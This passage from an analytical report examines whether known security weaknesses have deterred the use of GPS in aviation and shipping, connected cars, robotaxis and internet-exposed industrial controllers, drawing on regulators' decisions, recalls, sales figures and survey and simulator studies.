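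Interference still causes problems for aircraft. Spoofing may trigger warnings to pull up from terrain that isn't there. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that GPS receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Ron Hay, president of an international pilots' federation, told ABC 17 News that interference is "becoming normalized", and feared that pilots would stop trusting genuine warnings. Jamming may also have caused a crash. *US military GPS jamming caused plane crash in New Mexico, report says* (Combs, 2026) describes the finding, which led a member of Congress to complain to the Pentagon.

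Regulators have chosen to keep aircraft flying through the interference. ICAO's assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for causing it (ICAO, 2025), but EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that it will persist for the foreseeable future. The plan aims to maintain safety and, where possible, avoid any loss of airspace capacity. In the short term, ICAO similarly aims to sustain air navigation services during interference, according to its *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*. EASA's director credits short-term measures such as pilot awareness with containing the threat so far, but wants more done (Papageorgiou, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*, 2026).

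Interference has held back one change, the retirement of older navigation equipment on the ground. European rules would restrict conventional procedures from 2030 in favour of a newer navigation standard that relies heavily on satellites. The action plan schedules an amendment to those rules, partly to address the restrictions on conventional landings, and calls for keeping enough ground beacons for a backup. OPSGROUP's working group likewise called for reversing the trend away from ground equipment. Careen wants governments to keep this equipment until there are robust alternatives, but says the answer "is not to turn back the clock on satellite navigation".

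Airlines use GPS as much as before, but its known vulnerability to interference has made authorities less willing to rely on it alone. This is a narrow form of deterrence, and counting GPS receivers would not reveal it.

### Tartu: an airport with no backup

Finnair suspended flights from Helsinki to Tartu, Estonia, from the end of April to early June 2024 because of GPS interference. Two flights had turned back in late April because they could not make their approach. At Tartu, unlike most airports Finnair served, every usable approach procedure needed GPS. Finnair resumed the route after the airport introduced an approach that used ground radio beacons.

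The cause is clearer here than in most cases of deterrence. Finnair gave GPS interference as its reason for suspending flights, and it kept serving other Baltic airports where its pilots could land without GPS. Flights resumed after the airport changed its procedures, even though the jamming continued. Latvia, Estonia's southern neighbour, recorded more than twice as many interference events in 2024 as in 2023.

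Finnair suspended flights to Tartu until the airport had a second approach procedure, which is comparable to delaying the deployment of other systems until they are redesigned. The loss was small because passengers could still reach Estonia through Tallinn. But if Tartu had lacked the money or equipment for the second procedure, the suspension might have lasted as long as the war.

### Ships in the Gulf

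Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed in 2026 while interference there surged. According to Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, the Gulf accounted for 98% of ship-jamming events worldwide in the first quarter, up from 57% in the previous quarter. The timing alone does not show that jamming caused the collapse in shipping.

But Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) reported on 6 March that traffic had fallen mainly because of missiles and drone strikes. Later data from UKMTO, a British office that relays warnings to merchant ships, support this. Its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) shows that reports of interference were below their March peak by early August, but traffic was still about 90% below its pre-war level. Traffic had briefly recovered in late June, after a peace memorandum, then fell again when the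 ceasefire ended in July and attacks on ships resumed. UKMTO judged physical attack the greater concern.

The traffic figures probably overstate the collapse. UKMTO counts ships from the positions they broadcast, so it misses any that switch off their transmitters to avoid attack. Still, traffic followed the fighting much more closely than it followed the jamming.

Interference later worsened again. By November it was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation (Harding, 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*). A crew with radar, charts and a view of the coast can get a ship through a strait without GPS, but this takes more work and increases the risk of collision.

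Some of the interference probably comes from the countries whose trade it harms. Humphreys, the Texas engineer, expects Gulf states to disrupt their own air and sea traffic if that diverts Iranian drones, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*. A government choosing between a delayed tanker and a drone strike on a city will keep jamming. Shipowners then bear a loss they can't prevent or charge to anyone.

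Fugro, a Dutch company that maps the seabed for offshore projects, could not always work around GPS jamming. Its chief executive, Mark Heine, said in MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026) that the company had work but sometimes couldn't do it "because you have no navigation". A survey vessel needs a more exact position than a cargo ship does, because a map that puts a pipeline ten metres from its true location is of little use to the customer.

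Disruption linked to the war cost Fugro €25 million in earnings by the end of October, including €10 million in the third quarter. The total includes losses from both jamming and restrictions on ship movements, which Fugro didn't report separately. Some customers also changed their plans or used their own vessels for work they would otherwise have given to Fugro. If those vessels worked in the same jammed waters, jamming can't be the only reason Fugro lost business.

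Fugro responded by fitting several vessels with new antennas and software that filter out or block jamming, and it plans to equip the rest of its fleet in exposed areas. Heine said the equipment "makes a difference already". The company also sells satellite positioning services, so it has an interest in showing that the problem can be solved. But it had no reason to exaggerate a loss to its own shareholders, and it attributed the idle vessels directly to a known weakness.

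Brief interference seems to have little effect on shipping. On the night of 29 January 2026, at least seven ships approaching the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach broadcast false positions, and one container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots. All of them reached port safely (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*). The likely cause was a US government GPS test that many of the crews may not have known about.

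### The Texas demonstrations and the drone rules

Researchers showed that spoofing could misdirect civilian craft years before it became common. In June 2012, six months after Iran claimed to have captured the RQ-170, Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas took control of a small helicopter drone at White Sands by spoofing its GPS. A safety pilot stopped it from crashing. In 2013, with the owner's permission, the team led a large yacht off course in the Mediterranean while its bridge instruments showed nothing wrong.

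Humphreys recommended to Congress in July 2012 that civilian drones weighing more than 18 pounds be required to carry navigation systems certified as spoof-resistant before flying in national airspace. The threshold would have exempted most hobbyists' drones, which can do less damage, and placed the cost on heavier and more expensive aircraft.

The FAA didn't include such a requirement in its 2016 rule for small drones. The rule allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds without requiring the aircraft to be certified, so a 40-pound drone with an ordinary GPS receiver could fly legally. It instead limited how drones were flown, normally requiring pilots to keep the drone in sight, stay below 400 feet and avoid flying over bystanders.

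Keeping the drone in sight is a partial defence against spoofing, because a pilot who sees it drifting away may be able to take over by hand. But the limits also reduce ordinary collisions, so they would have made sense even if nobody had spoofed a drone, and they are weak evidence that the Texas demonstrations influenced the rule.

That defence does not work when drones fly beyond the operator's sight, as they must for most delivery services. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule that would make such flights routine for drones of up to 1,320 pounds, 24 times the limit in the 2016 rule. Operators would need policies to protect their networks from intruders, but a spoofer can mislead a drone without entering any network. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted technical standards, so protection against false signals would depend largely on what those standards required.

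Drone use grew without the safeguard Humphreys had asked for. The FAA opened its drone register in December 2015, and within a decade businesses had registered hundreds of thousands of drones. The Texas demonstrations didn't stop the market from growing, though falling prices and better cameras increased demand over the same years. Later bans on Chinese drones also changed which models people could buy.

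The theoretical prediction about gatekeepers fits this case least well. The FAA had an expert's warning, a public demonstration and the power to refuse, yet it regulated the use of drones and not their navigation. One explanation is that criminals had little to gain from spoofing a small drone, so the FAA could reasonably have thought an attack too unlikely to justify the cost of certified receivers, at least while pilots were watching the drones.

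### ADS-B: a weakness that regulators made compulsory

Regulators required aircraft to carry ADS-B even though it can be exploited. An aircraft with ADS-B regularly broadcasts its identity and position by radio, usually taking the position from GPS. The messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them, so an outsider could in principle broadcast the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist.

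The FAA published its requirement in May 2010 and gave aircraft owners until January 2020 to comply. In the best-known demonstrations, researchers showed at security conferences in 2012 that outsiders could fake the broadcasts. The FAA kept its 2020 deadline, and European regulators also made the system compulsory for larger aircraft.

The FAA had considered the danger before the demonstrations. Its 2010 rule gave several reasons for going ahead:

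- ADS-B would provide more accurate and more frequent positions than radar, including in places that radar didn't cover.
- The FAA concluded that the broadcasts would not expose aircraft to more risk than they already faced. It based this on a security assessment that it did not publish.
- Encryption would limit the system's use internationally, since aircraft and controllers in every country need to read the messages.
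- Part of the radar network would remain as a backup.

The third reason resembles the Predator's key-sharing problem, on a much larger scale. The fourth is the strongest defence of the decision, because a controller who sees an aircraft on ADS-B but not on radar has reason to be suspicious. This defence is weaker where ADS-B fills gaps in radar coverage, and filling those gaps was one of the system's main attractions.

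The FAA was also an unusual aircraft regulator because it runs American air traffic control and stood to gain from more efficient traffic and cheaper surveillance.

Wartime GPS spoofing has since become a more common source of false ADS-B positions than forged messages. When a spoofer misleads an aircraft's GPS, the aircraft's own transmitter broadcasts the wrong position. EASA uses ADS-B broadcasts to detect GPS interference. They include a score from 0 to 11 for the quality of the position data, and EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad. A cluster of aircraft with low scores suggests jamming, while positions that imply an impossible speed suggest spoofing.

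### Rare deception and routine loss

The civilian cases fit the prediction that routine failures deter more than rare disasters. For example, a survey vessel might earn €40,000 a day and lose 30 days in a quarter to jamming. The company would lose €1.2 million, and its board could easily see the cause. The same vessel might also have a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a spoofed position causing a €200 million collision. That risk costs €100,000 a year on average, but in almost every year no loss appears in the accounts. The jamming losses therefore make new antennas much easier to justify than the collision risk does.

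Routine loss of GPS isn't enough to stop deployment, however. Almost all flights from Europe to Asia and the Middle East now encounter interference, a Honeywell executive told Aviation Week, and they keep flying because airliners have backups. Fugro's surveys and flights into Tartu also faced frequent interference, but they stopped because the surveys and the airport's approach procedures depended on GPS alone.

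This complicates the prediction that substitutes make deterrence more likely, because a substitute for only the vulnerable component can help keep the whole system in use. Ukraine's gunners could replace the Excalibur with another weapon, so they gave it up. An airliner's backup replaces only GPS, so the airline can keep the aircraft and the route.

Spoofing is a form of deception, but it has become routine around war zones, and it also causes a loss of function when an aircraft's GPS doesn't recover afterwards. EASA lets airlines handle harmless jamming internally but wants a report of every spoofing event, because new ones still reveal unfamiliar effects. EASA and EUROCONTROL's plan also calls for preparation against targeted spoofing, in which somebody deliberately misleads a particular aircraft. A single confirmed attack of that kind on an airliner might change behaviour more than large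 numbers of routine signal losses.

Drone delivery should be more vulnerable than airlines or cargo ships, because a small drone has little room for backup equipment and no pilot on board. Robotaxis are better protected, since many find their position by comparing sensor readings with a detailed map. Documented cases of drone delivery or robotaxi services pausing because of GPS interference are hard to find. Most of these services operate in cities far from the worst jamming, and when war brings jamming to a city, the authorities may already have grounded civilian drones for other reasons.

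## Cars: what drivers say about hacking, and what recalls and sales show

Millions of people decide for themselves whether to buy a car that could be hacked, whereas airlines and shipping companies decide how to handle unreliable GPS on behalf of their passengers and customers. In a famous 2015 demonstration, two researchers remotely took over a moving Jeep. Other researchers have asked thousands of people whether hacking would put them off connected or self-driving cars, so we can compare what people say with what they buy.

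### What drivers say

Many people say they worry about car hacking when asked. Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter (2015) collected 5,000 responses about self-driving cars from 109 countries, and *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* lists software hacking among the respondents' concerns.

How worried people seem about car hacking depends on the question. Vanian (2016), in *Should You Worry About Your Car Being Hacked?*, describes a survey of more than a thousand people that the car research company Kelley Blue Book presented at the end of February 2016, about seven months after the Jeep hack. Hacking ranked ninth of ten concerns, just ahead of carjacking, yet 62% said they were worried that future cars might be easy to hack. Karl Brauer of Kelley Blue Book thought the low ranking made sense because the average car on the road was about eleven years old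 and had no internet connection.

The results of a 2025 survey of 2,000 drivers sound much more alarming. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are smart, convenient, and open to cyberattacks* reports that 70% said they might consider buying an older, less connected car to reduce their risk. Self Driving Cars 360 adds that 87% said cybersecurity influenced what they bought, and Autofile reports that only 19% felt very confident their own vehicle was protected. The survey came from RunSafe Security, which sells protection against cyberattacks. It also asked directly about hacking, whereas Kelley Blue Book had asked people to weigh hacking against dangers such as drunk drivers.

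Researchers use academic surveys to try to measure how much a worry lowers people's intention to use self-driving vehicles. Respondents rate statements such as "using this vehicle would be risky", usually from 1 to 5. The researchers combine the ratings into scores for factors such as perceived risk and usefulness, then estimate how intention changes with one score when the others stay the same.

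Studies conflict on whether perceived risk makes people less willing to use driverless vehicles. *Understanding Autonomous Shuttle Adoption Intention* (Golbabaei, Yigitcanlar and colleagues, 2022) found that it lowered people's intention to use driverless shuttle buses in South East Queensland. *Key factors capturing the willingness to use automated vehicles for travel* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found much the same among 2,105 people in China. But in a survey of 824 people in Tehran about driverless public vans, *Examining the effect of moderating variables on autonomous public van acceptance model* (Naderi and Nassiri, 2023) found that the effect of perceived risk was −0.008, indistinguishable from zero.

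The Tehran data suggest how both results could be right. People who saw more risk had a lower intention to use the vans, with a correlation of −0.35, but they also tended to find the vans less useful and to distrust them more. When the model compared people who gave the same answers on usefulness and trust, perceived risk no longer predicted intention. A survey that leaves out distrust may therefore make the effect of distrust look like an effect of perceived risk. But adjusting for usefulness can also understate the effect of perceived risk, because some people may call a vehicle useless because they fear it.

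Perceived risk is also a poor measure of the fear of hacking. The three risk questions in Tehran were about whether the vans would be risky, perform badly or cost the respondent money. The only question about security and data privacy was one of five that made up the distrust score. An increase of one standard deviation in distrust (a typical difference between respondents) lowered intention by only 0.09 standard deviations, well under a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The effect of usefulness was more than four times as large.

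A survey in China by Zhou and colleagues included privacy among its risk questions. Among people reluctant to use automated cars, 180 were concerned about safety in extreme environments and 160 doubted the cars' safety in general. An effect of perceived risk in such a survey may therefore mostly reflect a fear of crashes.

Some researchers ask about hacking more directly. *A multinational empirical study of perceived cyber barriers to automated vehicles deployment* (2023) examines six barriers, including data privacy, connectivity and insurance. King and Halawi (2024), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity as a Component of Trust*, surveyed 209 American drivers and found that those who perceived greater cyber threats trusted self-driving cars less. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Influencing Consumer Willingness to Use AI-Driven Autonomous Taxis*, studied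 perceived risk in general, using 427 responses. They found that when people saw more risk, a robotaxi's usefulness had less effect on their willingness to ride in one.

### Drivers and passengers under simulated attack

Few drivers have experienced an attack, but experiments can show how people react to one. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) put volunteers in a Ford Focus body surrounded by a curved screen. They recruited 38 people, of whom 37 finished. Each participant took three 12-minute trips in which the simulated car drove itself on a motorway while they worked on a word-search puzzle. Participants could take the wheel at any time, but the car never prompted them to.

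One trip went normally. On another, the turn signals did not show on the car's displays. On the third, while the car was overtaking, a message on the central screen addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data the driver had typed in earlier. The driver could dismiss it by tapping "Pay after my trip". The car drove equally well on all three trips.

Nobody took control on the normal trip. Six people did after the signals failed and nine did after the ransom demand, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in how many people resumed the puzzle, with 24 doing so after the ransom demand and 32 after the signal failure.

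Trust scores on the questionnaires were no lower after the experiment than before it, and they did not differ significantly between the trips. Payre and colleagues still conclude that trust fell, based mainly on what the drivers did. They also point out that drivers who took control reported less trust than drivers who didn't, but the ones who took control may have been less trusting from the start. Only one of the six who took over after the signals failed said they had noticed the failure, so most of the others probably took over for a different reason.

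The people who took over after the ransom demand steered much less steadily than the automated car did, and one of them crashed about four seconds after seeing the demand. Nobody took over on the normal trip, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of suddenly having to steer at motorway speed. The crash shows how an attack on a car's screen could hurt somebody without affecting the controls. Still, 24 of the 33 people with usable data (73%) let the car keep driving with the ransom demand on its screen.

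Passengers in a simulated robotaxi reacted more strongly. For *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people three rides each along a five-mile route through a virtual Coventry. On one ride, the car changed its route without permission or explanation. On another, the passenger's tablet froze and showed a demand for payment to resume the trip.

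| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Intention to use the service fell by 0.77 points after the changed route and 1.06 after the ransom demand. Both drops are at least roughly ten times the effect of distrust in the Tehran survey. Even after a normal ride, the passengers' average intention was just below the middle of the scale. They were also an unusual group, since 80% had a master's degree or doctorate and most were under 31. Each passenger took three rides and filled in the same form after each, so they could have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

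UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports an even stronger reaction. Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and his team tested people in Britain and Japan using videos and driving simulations. He says most of them would never get into a self-driving car again if such cars were hacked today.

These experiments measure the effect of experiencing an attack, such as a taxi driving off course, rather than the effect of knowing that one is possible. To test whether that knowledge deters people, researchers could give everyone a normal ride and tell half of them beforehand that the car had a published security flaw. The effect would probably be much smaller than in Coventry.

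### From intentions to purchases

Intentions are weak evidence of what people will buy, but researchers often have to rely on them because the product is not yet on sale. Golbabaei and colleagues say they asked about intention because driverless shuttles were not yet commercially available, and Zhou and colleagues likewise asked about a kind of automated car that was not on sale in China. Respondents had to imagine the product, its price and the alternatives, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. Golbabaei and colleagues cite an estimate that the standard model of technology acceptance can predict nearly 40% of the variation in people's intentions and behaviour, leaving most of it unexplained.

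The sample may also be unrepresentative. Respondents in Tehran were 25 years old on average and had answered an invitation on social media, and only about 5% of invitations led to a completed questionnaire. People who volunteer for a survey about driverless vans are probably more interested in them than people who don't.

Even if drivers answered sincerely, their answers don't show how many would act on them. If the 70% who might consider an older car all bought one, sales of new cars would collapse, which hasn't happened. If only one in twenty of them did, carmakers would lose 3.5% of their customers. That would be real deterrence and would cost carmakers a great deal of money, but it would be hard to detect because sales rise and fall by more than that for other reasons.

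### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took wireless control of a Jeep Cherokee for an article in Wired. They cut its transmission and later disabled its brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

The researchers had first warned the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about the flaw the previous October, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Vehicles to Prevent Wireless Carjacking*. SecurityWeek reports that the company released a software update a few days before the researchers went public, but it did not yet recall any cars.

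NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), a record from the US road safety regulator, shows that a mobile network provider blocked long-range access to the cars on 22 July. Fiat Chrysler filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles the next day, and on 24 July the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked. The company had worked on the problem privately for about nine months, then announced the recall within days of the article. Its speed is less impressive given that engineers had already written the new software.

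At that point NHTSA had no record of any complaint, crash or injury from the flaw. The only incident on file was the demonstration. No customer had yet suffered a loss, so the recall goes against the prediction that routine losses influence companies more than rare disasters do.

The regulator's powers help explain this. Costa-Roberts calls the recall voluntary, but *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a USA Today report that the company acted under government pressure. According to Scientific American, Fiat Chrysler was already in trouble with the government for mishandling 23 earlier recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. A carmaker with a better record might have persuaded the regulator to accept the update without a recall.

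Owners could install the repair from a USB drive the company mailed them, download it themselves or go to a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) tracks the results.

| Date of report | Vehicles dealt with | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

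The count includes cars that turned out not to need the repair. A year after the demonstration, about one in five affected cars still had to be dealt with, although the network block had already addressed the long-range danger. A second recall for the same kind of flaw covered only 7,810 vehicles, and owners or dealers had dealt with 96% of those by October 2016, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508* (2016). NHTSA (2015) wrote to the company in September 2015 about how effective both repairs were.

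This was a fairly complete redesign. The cars stayed on the road and kept their internet connections. The outcome fits Anderson and Moore's argument well that sellers respond to bad publicity by fixing the product, though in this case a regulator was watching.

### Sales and share prices after the hack

Jeep sales kept growing after news of the hack broke in late July 2015. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, reported that Jeep sales that July were 23% higher than a year earlier. August is a better test, because most of July came before the news. According to FCA US, Jeep sales in August rose 18% to the highest monthly total in the brand's history. The Cherokee, the model that the researchers had hijacked, had its best August ever. The Auto Channel's *Fiat Chrysler Jeep Dodge RAM August 2016 U.S. Sales* (2016) reports that in August 2016 Jeep sales rose another 12% and Cherokee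 sales rose 41%.

Jeep's sales rose 18% year on year in August 2015, but the hack could still have deterred some buyers. If sales would otherwise have grown by 23% again, the hack reduced them by about 4% (118 Jeeps instead of 123 for every 100 sold a year earlier). Growth rates often change by five points from one month to the next, so the true loss could easily have been zero. It could also have been larger, since conditions in August were unusually good. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2015) credits low interest rates and cheap petrol with keeping sales of trucks and utility vehicles strong.

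Some buyers may have switched to less connected models. Sales of the Jeep Compass, which was not part of the recall, rose 58% in August, the largest increase of any Jeep. If people frightened by the hack bought a Compass instead of a Cherokee, Jeep's total sales would not show it. But the Compass had also had its best July ever, and most of that month came before the news, so it was popular for other reasons too.

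Small differences in these figures also deserve little weight because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, charged Fiat Chrysler with misreporting its monthly sales between 2012 and 2016. The company paid $40 million to settle the charges in 2019. The figures can still rule out a collapse in demand for Jeeps, which dealers and rivals would have noticed, but not a loss of a few per cent.

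Researchers have also looked for damage in share prices, using event studies, which compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price they would expect given the wider market's movement. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) found no statistically significant effect across 201 American car recalls from 1980 to 2016. Guo studied 1,165 recalls by ten carmakers and found a negative effect that was not statistically significant. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Marechal, Celeny and colleagues) found no significant market-wide effect from cyber incidents at companies of all kinds between 2012 and 2022.

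None of these studies isolates the effect of the Jeep hack, and an average over hundreds of events can hide a few that caused large losses. Guo found that in severe recalls, makers of practical cars did worse than luxury brands. Still, a carmaker would not conclude from this research that shareholders punish exploitable products.

Connected cars continued to spread after 2015, partly because governments wanted them to. Since 2018 the European Union has required new car models to carry a mobile connection that calls the emergency services after a serious crash. Regulators thought the benefit was worth the extra exposure to hacking, as the FAA did when it made aircraft broadcasts compulsory. The emergency connection normally stays dormant until a crash, so it exposes a car much less than a permanent internet link does.

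### Switching off a feature

In 2016, Nissan responded to a known security weakness in its Leaf electric car by withdrawing a feature, but kept selling the car. That February, the security researcher Troy Hunt revealed that strangers could operate the heating and air conditioning in other people's Leafs over the internet and look up records of the cars' trips. He had told Nissan about a month earlier. Nissan took the Leaf phone app offline almost immediately after he published, and later released a new version.

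Nissan's shutdown of the remote service is a rare case of a company stopping something because of a published weakness, with almost no other apparent motive. The shutdown was also a minor loss, since owners could no longer warm up the car remotely but could still drive it. The flaw did not affect steering or brakes, so Nissan was protecting its customers' batteries and privacy more than their lives. It could probably have acted just as easily when Hunt first wrote to it, which suggests that publicity influenced the decision more than the flaw did.

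Later flaws mostly led to quick repairs. In September 2016 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent showed that they could remotely operate a moving Tesla's brakes, and Tesla sent its cars a fix over the internet within about ten days. In November 2024 two researchers told Subaru that they could unlock and track its cars through a company website, and Subaru fixed the flaw within a day. Neither company stopped selling cars. Carmakers have little reason to withdraw cars over such flaws, because the internet connection that exposes the cars to hacking also lets the companies repair large numbers of them quickly and cheaply.

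Carmakers now even pay people to find security flaws. At a January 2025 contest that Tesla supported as a partner, competitors found 49 previously unknown flaws in car systems and chargers in three days and won $886,250, according to ABI Research's *49 Zero-Day Exploits Found in 3 Days of Hacking* (2025). Tesla probably wouldn't support such an event if it expected each disclosure to drive customers away.

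Thieves in Texas stole more than 100 cars in 2016 after gaining access to databases of key codes, according to ZwillGen. Such thefts cost the owner or an insurer money, but the carmaker has already been paid. The economists' reasoning therefore implies that carmakers will act more slowly on these thefts than on a flaw that could lead to a recall.

### Regulation 155 and the withdrawn models

Until the 2020s, regulators mostly dealt with car hacking after cars were on the road. UN Regulation 155 made cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. In the EU, it took effect for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024.

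Under the regulation, a carmaker must first show that it has a system for managing a car's cyber risks from development until after production ends. It must then show that it has used the system to assess each model and deal with the risks it found. If it fails either test, the authority must refuse approval, and the carmaker can't sell the model. After approval, the carmaker must keep watching for new attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

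Several older models left the European market around the 2024 deadline, among them Porsche's petrol Macan, most versions of its 718 sports car and Volkswagen's small Up. Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, said the Up would have needed completely new electronics and that this would have been too expensive.

Whether such an update pays depends mainly on how many more cars the company expects to sell. Suppose new electronics cost €100 million. At a profit of €2,000 per car, the company must sell another 50,000 cars to recover the money. At €500 per car, which might be the profit on a small city car, it must sell 200,000. If each model would sell 60,000 more before its replacement arrived, the company would update the expensive car and drop the cheap one, even if both had the same weaknesses.

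Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU but kept selling it in the United States, where Regulation 155 doesn't apply. This is close to the right test of the theory, in which the same technology faces two sets of rules. American buyers could have read the same news about car hacking, and the car was no safer there, so the rule explains the withdrawal much better than buyers' fear does. Porsche had an electric Macan ready to take over, which made the decision easier. But the company later named the missing petrol models as one reason for lower deliveries in Europe, so the rule seems to have reduced sales by more than the electric Macan made up.

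Exploitability still contributed to the withdrawals, since regulators would have had little reason to write such a rule if researchers hadn't shown that strangers could take over a car. If that is right, the withdrawals count as deterrence in the sense used here. But the link is indirect, because regulators responded to weaknesses in cars generally, and carmakers responded to the cost of approval. A model could fail to get approval because its maker had designed it before the required procedures existed and couldn't justify redoing the work, even if nobody had ever found a serious flaw in it.

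The withdrawn cars may not have been the most exposed to hacking, since designs from the early 2010s tend to have less software and fewer connections than the models that replaced them. If the newer cars are better protected, the rule has made the roads safer, but a buyer who wanted an older, less connected car to avoid hackers now has fewer to choose from. It is more accurate to say that the cost of compliance deterred manufacturers from selling these cars, and that this cost exists because cars can be hacked.

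### Robotaxis

The risk of hacking should deter the deployment of robotaxis more than that of private cars. A robotaxi company usually runs its own fleet, so it would pay for much of the damage from a hack and lose income while the cars stood idle. One flaw could also affect every car at once, and Morgan warns that attackers might compromise networks of hundreds of vehicles. Passengers who are nervous about hacking can take an ordinary taxi instead.

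The services have still grown quickly. Liu and colleagues report that the Chinese company Baidu had 400 driverless cars in Wuhan in 2024, and that the company had provided over 6 million trips. Waymo, the largest American operator, went from about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to more than 400,000 by February 2026. Many people are evidently willing to ride in cars they have heard could be hacked. This doesn't refute Morgan's prediction, which is about what passengers would do after an actual attack. It also doesn't show how many people stayed away, because a new service can grow fast while most of the public avoids it.

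Security plays a modest part in permits. California requires companies that want to deploy driverless cars to certify that the vehicles meet current industry standards for resisting and detecting cyberattacks. Companies certify this themselves, much as drone manufacturers would under the FAA's proposed rule. The US rule on Chinese and Russian vehicle technology is stricter, but it applies based on where the technology comes from, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it.

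In the best-known loss of a robotaxi permit, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The accident did not involve hacking. The state also accused Cruise of withholding information about it, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Regulators could also suspend an operator if a hijacked robotaxi injured somebody, and the hacking demonstration that led to Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall suggests that they might not wait for an injury.

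## Internet scans and attack records: industrial control systems

A researcher who finds a badly protected water pump on the internet often can't tell who owns it. According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of the industrial control systems reachable from the internet are on consumer and mobile networks. The records there often name the telephone company instead of the utility or factory that runs the equipment. This makes it harder to get a repair to the owners than it was after the Jeep hack, when Fiat Chrysler could mail one to the owners of the affected cars.

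Several organisations regularly scan the internet and count the industrial control systems connected to it. Researchers can use these counts to check whether owners disconnected equipment after a warning or an attack.

### Why controllers accept unchecked commands

A programmable logic controller is a small, tough computer that reads sensors and operates machinery. In a water tower, it might start a pump when the level drops below three metres and stop it at five. Staff watch the process on a screen that may be many miles away.

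Many controllers act on any properly formed command, whoever sent it. Modbus, the most widespread protocol for industrial equipment, has no built-in security, as Umbelino (2026) explains in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a report for the security company Bitsight. Engineers designed much of this equipment for isolated networks, where anyone able to send a command was already inside the plant. In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) write that owners still rely on a protected perimeter because securing the equipment itself may be too expensive. An intruder who gets past the perimeter can then send commands that many controllers will carry out.

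Secure versions of almost every industrial protocol now exist, but Umbelino reports that few plants use them. The hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, and engineers are reluctant to change a process that works. Rodda and Mavroudis found devices with critical flaws that owners had left unrepaired for years, and suspect that the cost of stopping the plant is one reason.

Delaying a security update can be sensible. Suppose installing an update would stop a factory for four hours and cost it $200,000 in lost output, while the flaw it fixes has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000 a year, so the factory should wait for its next planned shutdown unless that is more than four years away.

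This argument is much weaker for a controller that anyone can reach from the internet, because the owner can usually block that access by changing the modem or firewall in front of the controller, without altering the controller. Counts of exposed controllers are therefore a fairer test of whether owners respond to known weaknesses than counts of old software.

### How scanners count, and what they miscount

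Shodan and Censys, two commercial search engines for connected devices, send queries to addresses across the internet and record the replies, which often include a controller's make and model. Shadowserver, a non-profit group, scans for 19 industrial protocols and reports what it finds to network owners, according to its *Accessible ICS Report*. Bitsight counts how many different addresses respond each month.

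Some of the replies come from decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. *All that Glitters is not Gold*, a study that found about 150,000 exposed systems, estimated that 15% to 25% of them were decoys. Controllers on mobile connections also change address often, so a yearly total can include the same controller several times. Many of the real systems don't run critical plants. Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* (2024) found that more than half of about 40,000 American devices controlled building systems such as heating or lighting.

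The scanners also differ in what they count. In April 2024, Shadowserver reported 61,700 devices, Shodan 111,100 and Censys 237,200, though the Censys figure fell to 106,200 when Kopriva limited it to common industrial protocols (*It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, 2024). In August 2026, published counts of exposed Rockwell Automation controllers in the United States ranged from about 1,512 to 4,148. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in method. Only counts from the same scanner, using the same definition, can show a trend.

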